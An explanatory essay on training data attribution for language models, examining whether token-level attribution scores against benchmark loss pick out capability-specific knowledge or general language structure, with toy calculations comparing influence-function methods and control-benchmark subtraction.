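# Do attribution scores on training tokens identify the source of a capability or general language patterns?

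## What does it mean for a training token to carry a capability?

Training data attribution tries to trace a trained model's behaviour back to its training data, which for a language model is text. An attribution method gives each piece of text an attribution score, which estimates how much that piece changed some chosen output of the model. Researchers have mostly scored whole documents or passages. Some methods score single words, but those scores are hard to interpret. Suppose a word gets a high score for a model's answers on a medical exam. The model may have learned some medicine from that word, but it may also have learned a bit of English or exam layout that helps on other exams too.

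In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep a model from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous skills, by removing medical words from its training text. They chose the words with a classifier, a small model that sorts words into medical and non-medical. The classifier finds words related to medical knowledge, but they concede that the ideal filter would remove the words that directly improve the capability. These can be different words, because text can improve a capability without containing the related knowledge, or contain the knowledge without improving the capability. Rathi and Radford suggest attribution scores as one possible way to find the words that improve the capability, but whether that would work depends on what a high score means.

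### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word such as "metformin" may be several. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one tenth gives about 2.3, and certainty gives zero.

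Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient on a batch of text, which is how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) moved slightly. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Every position in the text contributes its own gradient, which makes it possible to score single tokens. Roughly, a position gets a positive score if the step that lowers the loss there would also lower the loss on the test. The loss of a passage is the sum of the losses at its positions, so in the simpler methods the passage's score is the sum of its token scores, each of which comes from the loss at one position. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, instead divides a sequence's score by the position at which the model does its computing. Those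 parts add up to the whole score too, but the part for one position also reflects the losses at later positions where the model used it as context.

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of what a model knows and can do comes from pretraining. But scoring a whole pretraining corpus takes so much compute that much of the research has looked at fine-tuning or at small models.

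A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. The benchmark loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct answers, is only a proxy for the capability. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) remark in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark score samples one facet of a capability and does not define it. A multiple-choice medical exam also rewards a model for reading English and for knowing that a lettered option follows a question, so the loss can fall even when the model's medical knowledge hasn't improved.

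### Stating, causing, and causing only that

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Metformin is a first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes", and a medical benchmark includes the question "Which disease do doctors mainly treat with metformin?" Saying that a token in that sentence carries "causal knowledge" of medicine could mean that it states the relevant fact, that learning from it lowered the benchmark loss, or that learning from it lowered the loss on medicine but not on everything else. A token can have one of these properties without the others.

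Whether a source states the fact in a model's answer depends only on the text of the source and the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports what the model wrote, whether word for word, as a paraphrase, or because the claim follows from it. The same sources would therefore corroborate the same answer from a different model, and a person could check them without using a model.

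No single token states a fact on its own. Saying that a token states a fact is shorthand for saying that predicting it from the preceding text requires the fact. For example, after "Metformin is a first-line treatment for", a model can predict "type" well only if it has learned what the drug is for. Predicting "diabetes" after "type 2" requires only familiarity with the phrase "type 2 diabetes". So if the fact can be located at any one token, that token is "type", even though the word looks uninformative by itself.

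The example also shows that training uses a token in two ways. "Metformin" is first a prediction target, then part of the context from which the model predicts "type". A score computed from the loss at "Metformin" alone covers only its use as a target. The parts into which *dattri-LLM* divides a score mix the two uses, because the model's computation at one position helps predict the next token and also provides context for later ones. Masking the loss on "Metformin" removes it as a target but keeps it as context for later predictions, whereas replacing it with a placeholder removes it from both uses.

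A counterfactual effect is a relation between a piece of text and a model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the aim of attribution as identifying training examples such that a model trained without them would no longer show the behaviour. Worledge and colleagues call such a source contributive and distinguish two ways of measuring its effect. One compares the loss on the answer for models trained with and without the source, and the other compares the models' outputs. The two measures can give different results. If removing the metformin page lowers the probability of "type 2 diabetes" from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss rises but the model still gives the right answer.

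It matters, too, what the alternative history is. Write *f* for the benchmark loss, θ for the parameters of the trained model and θ₋z for those of a model trained without the text *z*. Matlin and colleagues separate three questions:

- Removal asks for *f*(θ₋z) − *f*(θ), on average over the randomness of training.
- Reweighting asks how fast *f* changes as the weight of *z* in training moves from 1 to very slightly more than 1.
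- Replacement asks what happens to *f* when the mixture of data changes, say when legal pages take the place of some medical ones.

Most gradient-based scores estimate the effect of reweighting a training token. Most people who read the scores want to know the effect of removing the token, which an estimate for reweighting does not establish.

The effect of removing a set of tokens is specific to medicine if the loss rises on medical text but stays the same on history, arithmetic and ordinary prose. Checking this requires measuring the other domains, and Matlin and colleagues ask that every test of a data change report neighbouring capabilities and general language modelling alongside the target. Neighbouring capabilities are the hard part, which is why Rathi and Radford measured biology separately from other non-medical text. A token from which a model learns that words ending in "-itis"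 name inflammations will help with medicine and much of biology, but hardly at all with philosophy. Whether that token counts as specific to medicine depends on which domains are used as controls.

### How the properties come apart

People usually have in mind a token with all three properties. Suppose metformin were an obscure drug and our web page were the only one in the corpus to say what it treats. Predicting "type" in that sentence would then require knowing the fact, a model trained without that token would probably do worse on the metformin item, and the model's loss on history questions would stay about the same. Such tokens surely exist, but only for facts that are scarce in the training text.

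Metformin is a common drug, so a crawl of the web must state its use many times. Chang and colleagues ran one of their tests on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, and even in that small and rather tidy collection, 2.5 sentences on average stated each fact. In that case, the sentence on our page still states the fact as clearly as before, but removing it does nothing because the model learns the same fact elsewhere.

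*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple model in which each encounter with an example halves the loss on a test question. If the loss starts at 100, the first encounter reduces it to 50 and the second to 25, so the second copy gets half as much credit although it contains the same information. After ten copies, the loss is just under 0.1. Removing one copy raises it only to about 0.2, but removing all ten returns it to 100. Guu and colleagues tested their simulator on whole examples in fine-tuning, so the halving is an illustration, not a measurement of pretraining. The same pattern should hold in pretraining, though, where the text is probably more repetitive. *Integrated Influence* (2025) similarly argues that removing one example suppresses only what was unique to it, while whatever it shares with the rest of the data survives. To ask whether a token has an effect,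 one therefore has to specify what else is removed with it.

Predicting "for" after "treatment" in our sentence requires knowledge of which prepositions follow which nouns, but no medical knowledge. Knowing this grammar lowers the loss on the medical benchmark because the questions and answers are in English, and it lowers the loss on a law benchmark too. One "for" among billions makes no measurable difference, but if an experimenter masked the loss on all function words (short grammatical words such as "for", "is" and "the"), performance on every benchmark would very likely get worse.

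Attribution scores do pick up function words. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and others, who scored documents for their contribution to toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model pretrained on a billion tokens of web text. The document scores were driven by shared function words, stray outlier tokens in harmless text, and passages that really were toxic. Dropping the top-scoring half of the documents cut toxicity by 33 percent and worsened perplexity, a standard measure of general language modelling, by 21 percent. This is what we would expect if much of the score came from text that was useful for everything, but because the experiment removed whole documents, we can't tell what dropping only the function words would have done.

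The token then has a high score, but removing it changes nothing. Redundancy can also cause this. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, observe that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, even though adding both to the training set does about as much as adding one. Guu and colleagues seem to say the opposite, that redundant examples split the credit and so all rank low. The two claims are probably compatible, because the scores depend on whether the model has already learned the fact when they are computed. A model that has already learned from a thousand metformin pages has a low loss on each of them, so each has a small gradient and a small score. A model that has not yet learned the fact would gain from any one of the pages, so each gets a high score, calculated as if the other 999 were absent. Heo and colleagues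 studied training examples in small classifiers and in instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions with model answers). Their algebra also applies to tokens, but the effect may not be the same size.

The score can also be wrong. Influence functions, the best-known family of methods, estimate the effect of removal with a formula that assumes training has settled at a minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the true effect of removing one example is very sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Because of this sensitivity, when a token scores high but retraining without it shows no change, the token may have no effect or one smaller than the noise.

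### Why "causal or merely correlated" is not enough

Dividing high-scoring tokens into those that cause a capability and those merely correlated with it leaves out tokens that cause something broader. Sindlinger and colleagues come close to this division when they warn that a training example may score high for a test item because of a feature that merely occurs alongside the property of interest. If that feature has no effect on the loss, the score is mistaken. If it does have an effect, the score is correct and the token is a cause, but of something broader than the capability we asked about. The word "for" is a cause of this second kind, so it is not a mere correlate, although calling it causal suggests that it has something to do with diabetes.

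Much text seems to fall between the preposition and the fact. Chang and colleagues scored passages from the full 160-billion-token pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that many influential passages state the fact, while others support the same answer by making a type of relation, a common entity or a name more likely in general. In our example, a page of dietary advice that contains "type 2 diabetes" forty times but never mentions metformin could make "type 2 diabetes" a likelier answer to any question about a disease. This helps when that answer is right and presumably hurts otherwise. The page is about medicine and affects the metformin item, but it does not contain the knowledge that the item tests.

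Suppose an experimenter removes the high-scoring tokens, retrains the model, and finds that its medical loss has risen. This shows that the tokens contributed to the model's performance on medical text, but they could have done so by teaching it medicine or by teaching it English. A retraining ablation that measures only the target domain can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What hangs on the answer

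The most pressing use is removing dangerous capabilities. Developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and that those of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. These filters select data by subject. A filter based on attribution scores could in principle catch text that contributes to a dangerous capability but looks harmless. But if high scores mostly reflect general language, such a filter would damage the whole model and might weaken the dangerous capability less than the others. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering by content works rather well as a substitute, at least for medicine and at the scales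 they tested. Their content filter also removes some general language, because they wanted it to mark whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", for example, it removes "the" along with the other words.

People who choose training data face the reverse problem, because they want to add data that helps. Matlin and colleagues argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run it was computed for, whereas a property that explains the ranking can be tested on new data. If that property turns out to be "well-formed English prose", a quality filter that takes little compute and no gradients would have found the same documents. High scores are also a poor guide to choosing the next batch when the top-scoring items resemble one another. In Heo and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, standard influence-based selection did worse than random selection.

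People who use attribution to explain a model risk giving a plausible explanation based on the wrong text. Someone tracing a false medical claim to its origin needs sources that both state the falsehood and contributed to the model's claim, but Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods can flag training text unrelated to the content of the answer. There may also be no single origin. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which reports scores for whole sequences in pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters, found that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence on a typical output. It also found that the influence of any one sequence is still much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence, so the influence of a single token must usually be even smaller.

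## How is a training token scored against benchmark loss?

A token score starts from the effect of one training step. Write *L* for the loss at one token of a training document and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step; *f* is again the benchmark loss. A step on that token alone moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇*L*, where ∇ stands for the gradient. If the step is small, the benchmark loss changes by about

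−η (∇*f* · ∇*L*).

The simplest attribution score is the dot product of the two gradients, which multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds up the results. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a dot product of 3, the benchmark loss falls by about 0.03. Published formulas differ in sign because some describe adding a piece of text and others removing it. Here a positive score means that training on the token lowers the benchmark loss.

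### From one step to a whole training run

A single step leaves out everything that training does afterwards. Influence functions replace it with an idealised retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise *J*, the average loss over *N* training examples. Now add the loss *L* of one example with a small extra weight ε, and let training settle at its new minimum, θ(ε). The gradient of the total loss is zero there:

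∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε∇*L*(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

*H*(dθ/dε) + ∇*L* = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*,

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. The benchmark loss therefore changes at the rate −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*, and the influence score is this quantity without the minus sign. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's summary, point out that ε = 1/*N* corresponds to adding a second copy of the example and ε = −1/*N* to removing the existing one. Because the formula is a straight-line approximation, the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign. The algebra is the same whether *L* is the loss of a document or of one token.

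Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each direction by the curvature in that direction. In a model with two parameters, both gradients might be (1, 1), with a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. The plain dot product is 2, and each parameter contributes half of it. The influence score is 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, nearly all of it from the second parameter. One more example hardly moves a parameter with high curvature, because moving it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to choose how to adjust a model's internal activations, describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

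### What the formula estimates in a real network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that there is only one minimum, that the loss curves upwards from it in every direction, and that the change of weight is infinitesimal. Language models generally violate the first three assumptions. They have so many parameters that many settings fit the data about equally well, so the curvature is zero in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature at that point can be negative. If the second curvature in the example were −0.1, the score would be −9.9, even though a small step on the training example would still lower the benchmark loss. Assuming an infinitesimal change causes almost no error when someone removes one token among billions, but the error matters when they remove a million.

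Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a positive constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The score is then defined for any network, but it depends on λ. In the example, setting λ = 1 reduces the score from 10.1 to 1.0.

With these repairs, the formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed that it instead estimates what they named the proximal Bregman response function. This function gives the model that results from adjusting the finished model to fit one example slightly better or worse, while penalising changes in its predictions on the training data and movement of its parameters. "Bregman" refers to how the change in predictions is measured, and "proximal"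 to the penalty for moving away from the old parameters. For the loss that language models use, the first penalty amounts to training the model on its own predictions instead of the actual next tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that both penalties are zero at the finished parameters. The finished model is therefore a minimum of this new objective, even if training never reached a minimum of the old one, so the derivation holds.

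Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and real retraining into five parts. Three arise because the influence formula approximates a response function that differs from retraining: it starts from the finished model instead of a random one, penalises movement away from that model, and leaves out the extra training that an unconverged model would get. The other two are errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the matrix roughly, and in most networks they were at least ten times smaller. On five image classifiers for handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the response function, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. These correlations were based on only twenty examples per model, removed one at a time. A two-layer language model showed the same pattern, with unfinished training as the largest source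 of mismatch. On a small image classifier, the straight-line error rose sharply as more data was removed.

A high score on a token is evidence that slightly adjusting the finished model to fit that token better would lower the benchmark loss. It is weaker evidence about what the loss would have been if the model had never trained on the token. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, the internal mechanisms that a network develops during training. The final score of a token that helped form a circuit early in pretraining may not reflect that contribution.

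In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to score fine-tuning examples on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse of the curvature matrix, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour. This last problem would also apply to scores for pretraining tokens.

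### How a document's score splits into token scores

A language model's gradient has an entry for every parameter, which makes it hard to see where a score comes from, but the gradient has a simple form for a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights. At each position, the layer receives a list of numbers, the input activation *a*. The output gradient δ lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the layer's outputs at that position. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses the chain rule to write the position's contribution to the gradient as the outer product of δ and *a*, a table of every entry of δ times every entry of *a*. The document's gradient for the layer is the sum of these tables over all positions, so the document's score is also a sum over positions.

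Without the Hessian, each term of that sum is a product of two similarities. Let the subscript 0 mark the benchmark question, which for simplicity has only one position, and *t* a position in the training document. Then

score of position *t* = (δ₀ · δₜ)(*a*₀ · *a*ₜ).

Suppose δ₀ = (1, 0) and *a*₀ = (1, 1), and the training document has three tokens:

| Token | δ | *a* | δ₀ · δ | *a*₀ · *a* | Score |
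|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The document scores 0.9. Token 2 has the largest output gradient, but nearly all of it is on the layer's second output, which has no effect on the benchmark question. Token 3 has a small output gradient, and its score comes from a large activation. A token scores high when the layer is in a similar state at both positions and a similar change in its outputs would reduce both losses. Neither similarity depends on whether the two texts share a fact or only wording.

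In this toy case the positions are independent. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention carries information between positions. Grosse and colleagues warn that a position's score is therefore not the influence of the token at that position. The activation there includes information from all the preceding text, and the output gradient includes the effect on all later predictions. If attention gathered a sentence's content at its full stop, for example, the full stop could get most of the score even though another token mattered more.

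The heatmaps of Grosse and colleagues are also offset by one token, because the model predicts each token at the position before it and the heatmaps colour the position where the update happens. When the useful part of "President George Washington" is the prediction of "George", the colour falls on "President". In "Metformin is a first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes", the credit for predicting "type", which requires knowing what the drug is for, would fall on "for". A reader who overlooked the offset could wrongly conclude that the score follows grammar. Grosse and colleagues use their heatmaps to find the influential part of a passage, and say they learned little from whether a single token was positive or negative.

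### Masking a loss, deleting a token, deleting a document

Another option is to split the score by loss rather than by position. The score for "type" is then the dot product with the whole gradient of the loss at "type", including the parts that arise at earlier positions. Unlike a score by position, this score corresponds to an experiment that can be run by masking the loss on "type" and training again. In the toy case, both methods give the same token scores, so masking token 1 would leave the document with a score of −0.1.

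Deleting a token also changes the context for every token after it. Suppose that deleting token 1 reduces the activation at token 3 from (0, 3) to (0, 1) and changes nothing else. The score of token 3 drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and the document's score falls by 1.2 to −0.3, although token 1 scored only 1. Deletion can just as easily lower a document's score by less than the deleted token's score. It also produces odd text. Without "type", the model would train on "a first-line treatment for 2 diabetes" and learn to predict "2" after "for".

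Grosse and colleagues considered erasing a token either by removing its loss or by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, to zero. They admit that zeroing the embedding is not a satisfying definition of erasure. They can compute both versions for all tokens together, sharing the computation, but they mostly show the simpler scores by position.

Deleting a whole document removes all its token losses and leaves no surrounding sentence to repair. The sum of the token scores estimates the effect of this deletion, subject to the limits of the formula. A document score can therefore be a reasonable estimate even when the token scores poorly predict the effect of deleting individual words.

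### What the methods approximate, and what they cost

Five methods recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how much of the training run they take into account.

| Method | What stands in for retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Single steps at saved checkpoints | Gradients of the scored text at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | A linear version of the model on compressed gradients | Gradients from one or more models, and their compression |
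| EK-FAC | A nudge to the finished model, with factored curvature | One curvature fit per model, then gradients of the scored text |
| SOURCE | The training run, cut into uniform segments | Gradients and curvature for each segment |
| MAGIC | The derivative through the whole run | About one further training run per test output |

TracIn applies the one-step formula to several copies of the model saved during training and adds up the results. It omits curvature, so it doesn't account for how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one. Grosse and colleagues tested the plain gradient dot product on the finished 810-million-parameter model. Its scores matched the proximal Bregman response function less well than curvature-corrected scores did, and its top-scoring sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query.

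EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues brought to language models, makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC treats layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one for the activations and one for the output gradients, which have two million entries in total. It then corrects the size of the curvature in each direction. Without damping or this correction, the token score is still a product of two similarities, each adjusted by its own matrix. Suppose the first activation in the toy case is usually large across the training data, so the activation matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the output gradients need no adjustment. The three token scores become 0.25, −0.25 and 0.3, so token 3 now scores higher than token 1.

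After this fit, most of the compute goes into gradients for the text being scored, and computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore sometimes scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They note that this filter biases the results because it excludes text related to the query in meaning but not in wording. If a search selects text for shared vocabulary, finding that high-scoring text shares vocabulary with a benchmark is weak evidence. In other cases, they compressed the query gradients and scored one unfiltered sample of the corpus for many queries at once.

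*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained model as linear in its parameters and compresses each gradient by random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. The curvature matrix for these short lists is easy to invert. For 300 million weights and lists of 1,024 numbers, the table would fill more than a terabyte, so the software generates it in blocks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if the lists are too short, influential training points can become indistinguishable from unrelated ones. The proof concerns whole examples, but the risk is presumably greater for tokens, which individually have less influence.

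The other two methods follow the training run itself, so they do not need it to have converged. SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), accounts for the learning-rate schedule and for when in training an example appeared. It also gives flat directions the smaller weight they have in a finite run, whereas the inverse Hessian weights them as if training had gone on long enough to move all the way along them. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE reduces computation by dividing the run into segments and assuming that gradients and curvature stay statistically the same within each.

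*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops that assumption. It gives every training example a weight and computes the derivative of a test output with respect to all the weights, back through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that one such derivative takes about as much compute as training the model and can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, which it did almost perfectly in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. The predictions apply to one training run with a particular random seed. In principle, an experimenter could weight each token's loss instead, and the derivative would then estimate the effect of masking that loss. The obstacle is the compute this would take at pretraining scale. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which supplied the method for computing these derivatives, applied it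 to models of up to 2 billion parameters, for uses that included choosing data for instruction fine-tuning and for training image-and-text models.

### Scoring tokens by moving the model

Another method is to change the model and measure how much the loss on each training token changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a text that the model has generated. They train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make that text more likely and the other to make it less likely, with a rough curvature correction for each parameter. A training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies.

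For small steps, this difference is proportional to an ordinary influence score with the same curvature correction. It divides the score among the tokens' losses and leaves the context in place, so the matching experiment is to mask a token's loss. But taking the absolute value discards the sign, which is a serious defect when choosing which tokens to remove. The toy tokens would score 1, 0.4 and 0.3, so token 2 would rank second even though training on it raises the benchmark loss.

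Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and on 2 million tokens of literature. When a model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", the highlighted tokens in the top-scoring Wikipedia passage formed the same phrase. For a generated war story, the highlighted tokens in a battlefield scene included words specific to a battle, such as "flag", "fires" and "bullets". They also included several instances of "I", which would help with any first-person story.

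To test their ranking, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four generated texts and retrained the literary model. The loss on those texts rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by any comparison method, including TrackStar, a gradient method that Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining data. Because the experiment removed whole passages, it could not test the causal role of the highlighted tokens, which Berdoz and colleagues say they have not established. Their method also requires two passes over the training corpus for every text it traces.

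### Which layers to score

Researchers often compute scores from only some of a model's layers to save memory. Grosse and colleagues used the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each position separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters, and left out attention. They found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly over the depth of the network, but it followed wording in the bottom and top layers and more abstract themes in the middle layers. The choice of layers can therefore bias a score towards phrasing or content.

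The extreme case is a score from the word-embedding layer alone, which an influential 2022 study recommended. In one version of this score, only tokens that occur in both the training text and the test text contribute, so a paraphrase with no words in common can score only through other shared tokens, such as those that mark where a text begins or ends. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the recommendation. They corrupted the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30 percent of examples that scored worst, and trained again, with ten random seeds per configuration. Middle attention layers gave better estimates than the first layers. Vitel and Chhabra also suggest that a better choice of layers could improve on the poor results of Li and colleagues, who averaged over all layers.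 They tested how well the scores find corrupted fine-tuning examples, so it's an open question whether the same layers are best for pretraining tokens.

### What averaging over a benchmark does

Most of the work above traced one answer at a time. The benchmark loss is an average over many questions, so its gradient is the average of their gradients, and a token's score is the average of its scores on each question. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions. Learning to predict "type" in the metformin sentence scores 5 on the metformin question and 0 on all the others, for an average of 0.005. Learning to predict some function word scores 0.01 on every question, so its average is twice as high. The average correctly estimates the effect on the whole benchmark, but it ranks the function word above the token that teaches the fact.

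Averaging the gradients of many questions preserves the part they share and shrinks the part specific to each question. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions and are each three times as long as the shared part, averaging over 100 questions reduces their combined contribution to about 0.3 times the shared part's length. The shared part reflects English and the layout of the exam, but also any medical knowledge that most of the questions require. A token with a high average score may therefore contribute to broad medical learning, but the average is poorly suited to finding tokens that teach single facts.

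Vitel and Chhabra describe two further problems with averages. Opposite effects can cancel, so a token that scores 2 on half the questions and −2 on the other half averages zero, and a few very large scores can outweigh the rest. They propose ranking the training examples separately for each question and layer and then combining the ranks, which limits the influence of large scores. This doesn't help the metformin token, because one first place among 1,000 rankings barely changes the combined rank. Keeping a separate score for each question would help. With EK-FAC this takes moderate extra computation, since the same training gradients can be used for all the questions, but MAGIC would need a thousand passes back through training instead of one.

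## How does general language structure enter the scores, and can it be removed?

A training token and a benchmark question can have similar gradients because both depend on the same medical fact, or because both are in English. The dot product adds both kinds of similarity into one number. Several methods try to remove the similarity that comes from general language. They differ in what they treat as general and in how much of the medical similarity they also remove.

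### Two components of a gradient

Write the benchmark gradient as ∇*f* = *G* + *S*. The general component *G* is the part that most text shares, such as grammar, common words and format. The specific component *S* belongs to the capability that the benchmark tests. Split the token's gradient in the same way, as ∇*L* = *g* + *s*. Multiplying out gives

∇*f* · ∇*L* = *G* · *g* + *S* · *s* + *G* · *s* + *S* · *g*.

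If every general direction is at right angles to every specific one, the last two terms are zero and the score is *G* · *g* + *S* · *s*. A token can then get a high score from grammar alone if *G* is large. *G* is often large for a benchmark, because averaging over questions preserves what they share more than what differs between them.

Scoring whole training passages has a similar effect. The general parts of the gradients of a thousand tokens mostly point the same way and add up, while the specific parts point in many directions and partly cancel. Chang and colleagues noticed that the irrelevant passages among their top results were often long or repetitive, and they suspect that many slight similarities added up to a large score. Scoring single tokens avoids this accumulation in the training text, but not in the benchmark.

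Researchers sometimes call this problem confounding. Sindlinger and colleagues call it a confound when a sentence scores high for a fact merely because it mentions one of the names involved. In an observational study, a confounder is a common cause. Smokers tend to drink more coffee and get more lung cancer, so coffee can look dangerous when it isn't. In attribution, "confounding" means only that two gradients share a part. Randomly assigning people to drink coffee would show that coffee doesn't cause lung cancer, but randomly assigning function words to a model's training text would confirm that function words lower the benchmark loss.

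To see how the usual scoring rules treat the shared part, suppose there are only two directions, general and specific, and the benchmark gradient is (3, 1). Function word A has the gradient (2, 0), and fact token B has the gradient (0.5, 2).

| Scoring rule | Function word A | Fact token B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 6 | 3.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Inverse Hessian, with curvature (9, 1) | 0.67 | 2.17 |
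| Dot product minus score for control benchmark (3, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Dot product minus score for control benchmark (3, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

The plain dot product gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3.5, and these are valid estimates. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the benchmark loss by about 0.06 and a step on B lowers it by about 0.035, so A is the better choice for getting the lowest loss after one step. But a purely medical token with the gradient (0, 6) would also score 6, so the score doesn't measure specificity.

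Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which rescales each gradient without changing its direction. A still ranks first because most of the benchmark gradient reflects general language structure, and A's gradient points in nearly the same direction.

The inverse Hessian reverses the order. It divides A's score of 6 by 9, giving 0.67. For B, it divides only the general contribution of 1.5 by 9 and leaves the specific contribution of 2 unchanged, giving a total of 2.17. High curvature along the general direction means that the rest of the training data already constrains the model there. If the model had never trained on A, other text would have taught it almost the same grammar. Both scores for A are therefore reasonable, since 6 estimates the effect of one extra step on A, while 0.67 estimates how giving A slightly more weight would change where training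 settles.

This correction discounts whatever is redundant in the corpus, which is not quite the same as what is general. It may discount medical vocabulary that appears all over the web as much as it discounts grammar. It may barely discount the layout of a medical exam, which carries no medical knowledge, because few web pages look like exams.

A real model's gradient has billions of entries, and none are labelled general or specific. A method meant to remove the general component therefore has to define it, usually as whatever the benchmark shares with some other text.

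### Subtracting a control benchmark

The most direct definition uses a second benchmark. Suppose a law exam has the same layout as the medical exam, and its gradient is (3, 0). We can score each token against both exams and subtract the law score from the medical score. A gets 6 − 6 = 0, and B gets 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. This is the same as scoring against the difference between the two benchmark gradients, (0, 1), because dot products are linear. The extra computation is modest, since the training gradients can be reused.

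The subtraction removes everything the two exams share, including any medicine the control exam tests. Suppose the control is a biology exam that requires half of the medical component, with gradient (3, 0.5). A still gets zero, but B now gets 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. This may suit someone who wants to remove medical knowledge and keep biology intact, because B gets less credit for what the two subjects share. But someone who wants to know where the model learned its medicine loses half of the real signal.

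The length of the control gradient matters too. If the law exam had the gradient (1.5, 0), perhaps because the model already does well on it, A would score 3 and B would score 2.75, so the function word would again score higher. A gradient of (6, 0) would give A a score of −6. One remedy is to remove from the medical gradient only its component along the law gradient. This leaves (0, 1) whatever the law gradient's length, but it doesn't address the overlap with biology.

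A token can also have a positive difference when training on it makes the model worse at both subjects. For example, a token with the gradient (−2, 1), perhaps from a badly garbled medical page, has a medical score of −5 and a law score of −6. The difference is +1 because training on the token harms the model's law performance more than its medical performance. Interpreting the difference therefore requires both scores.

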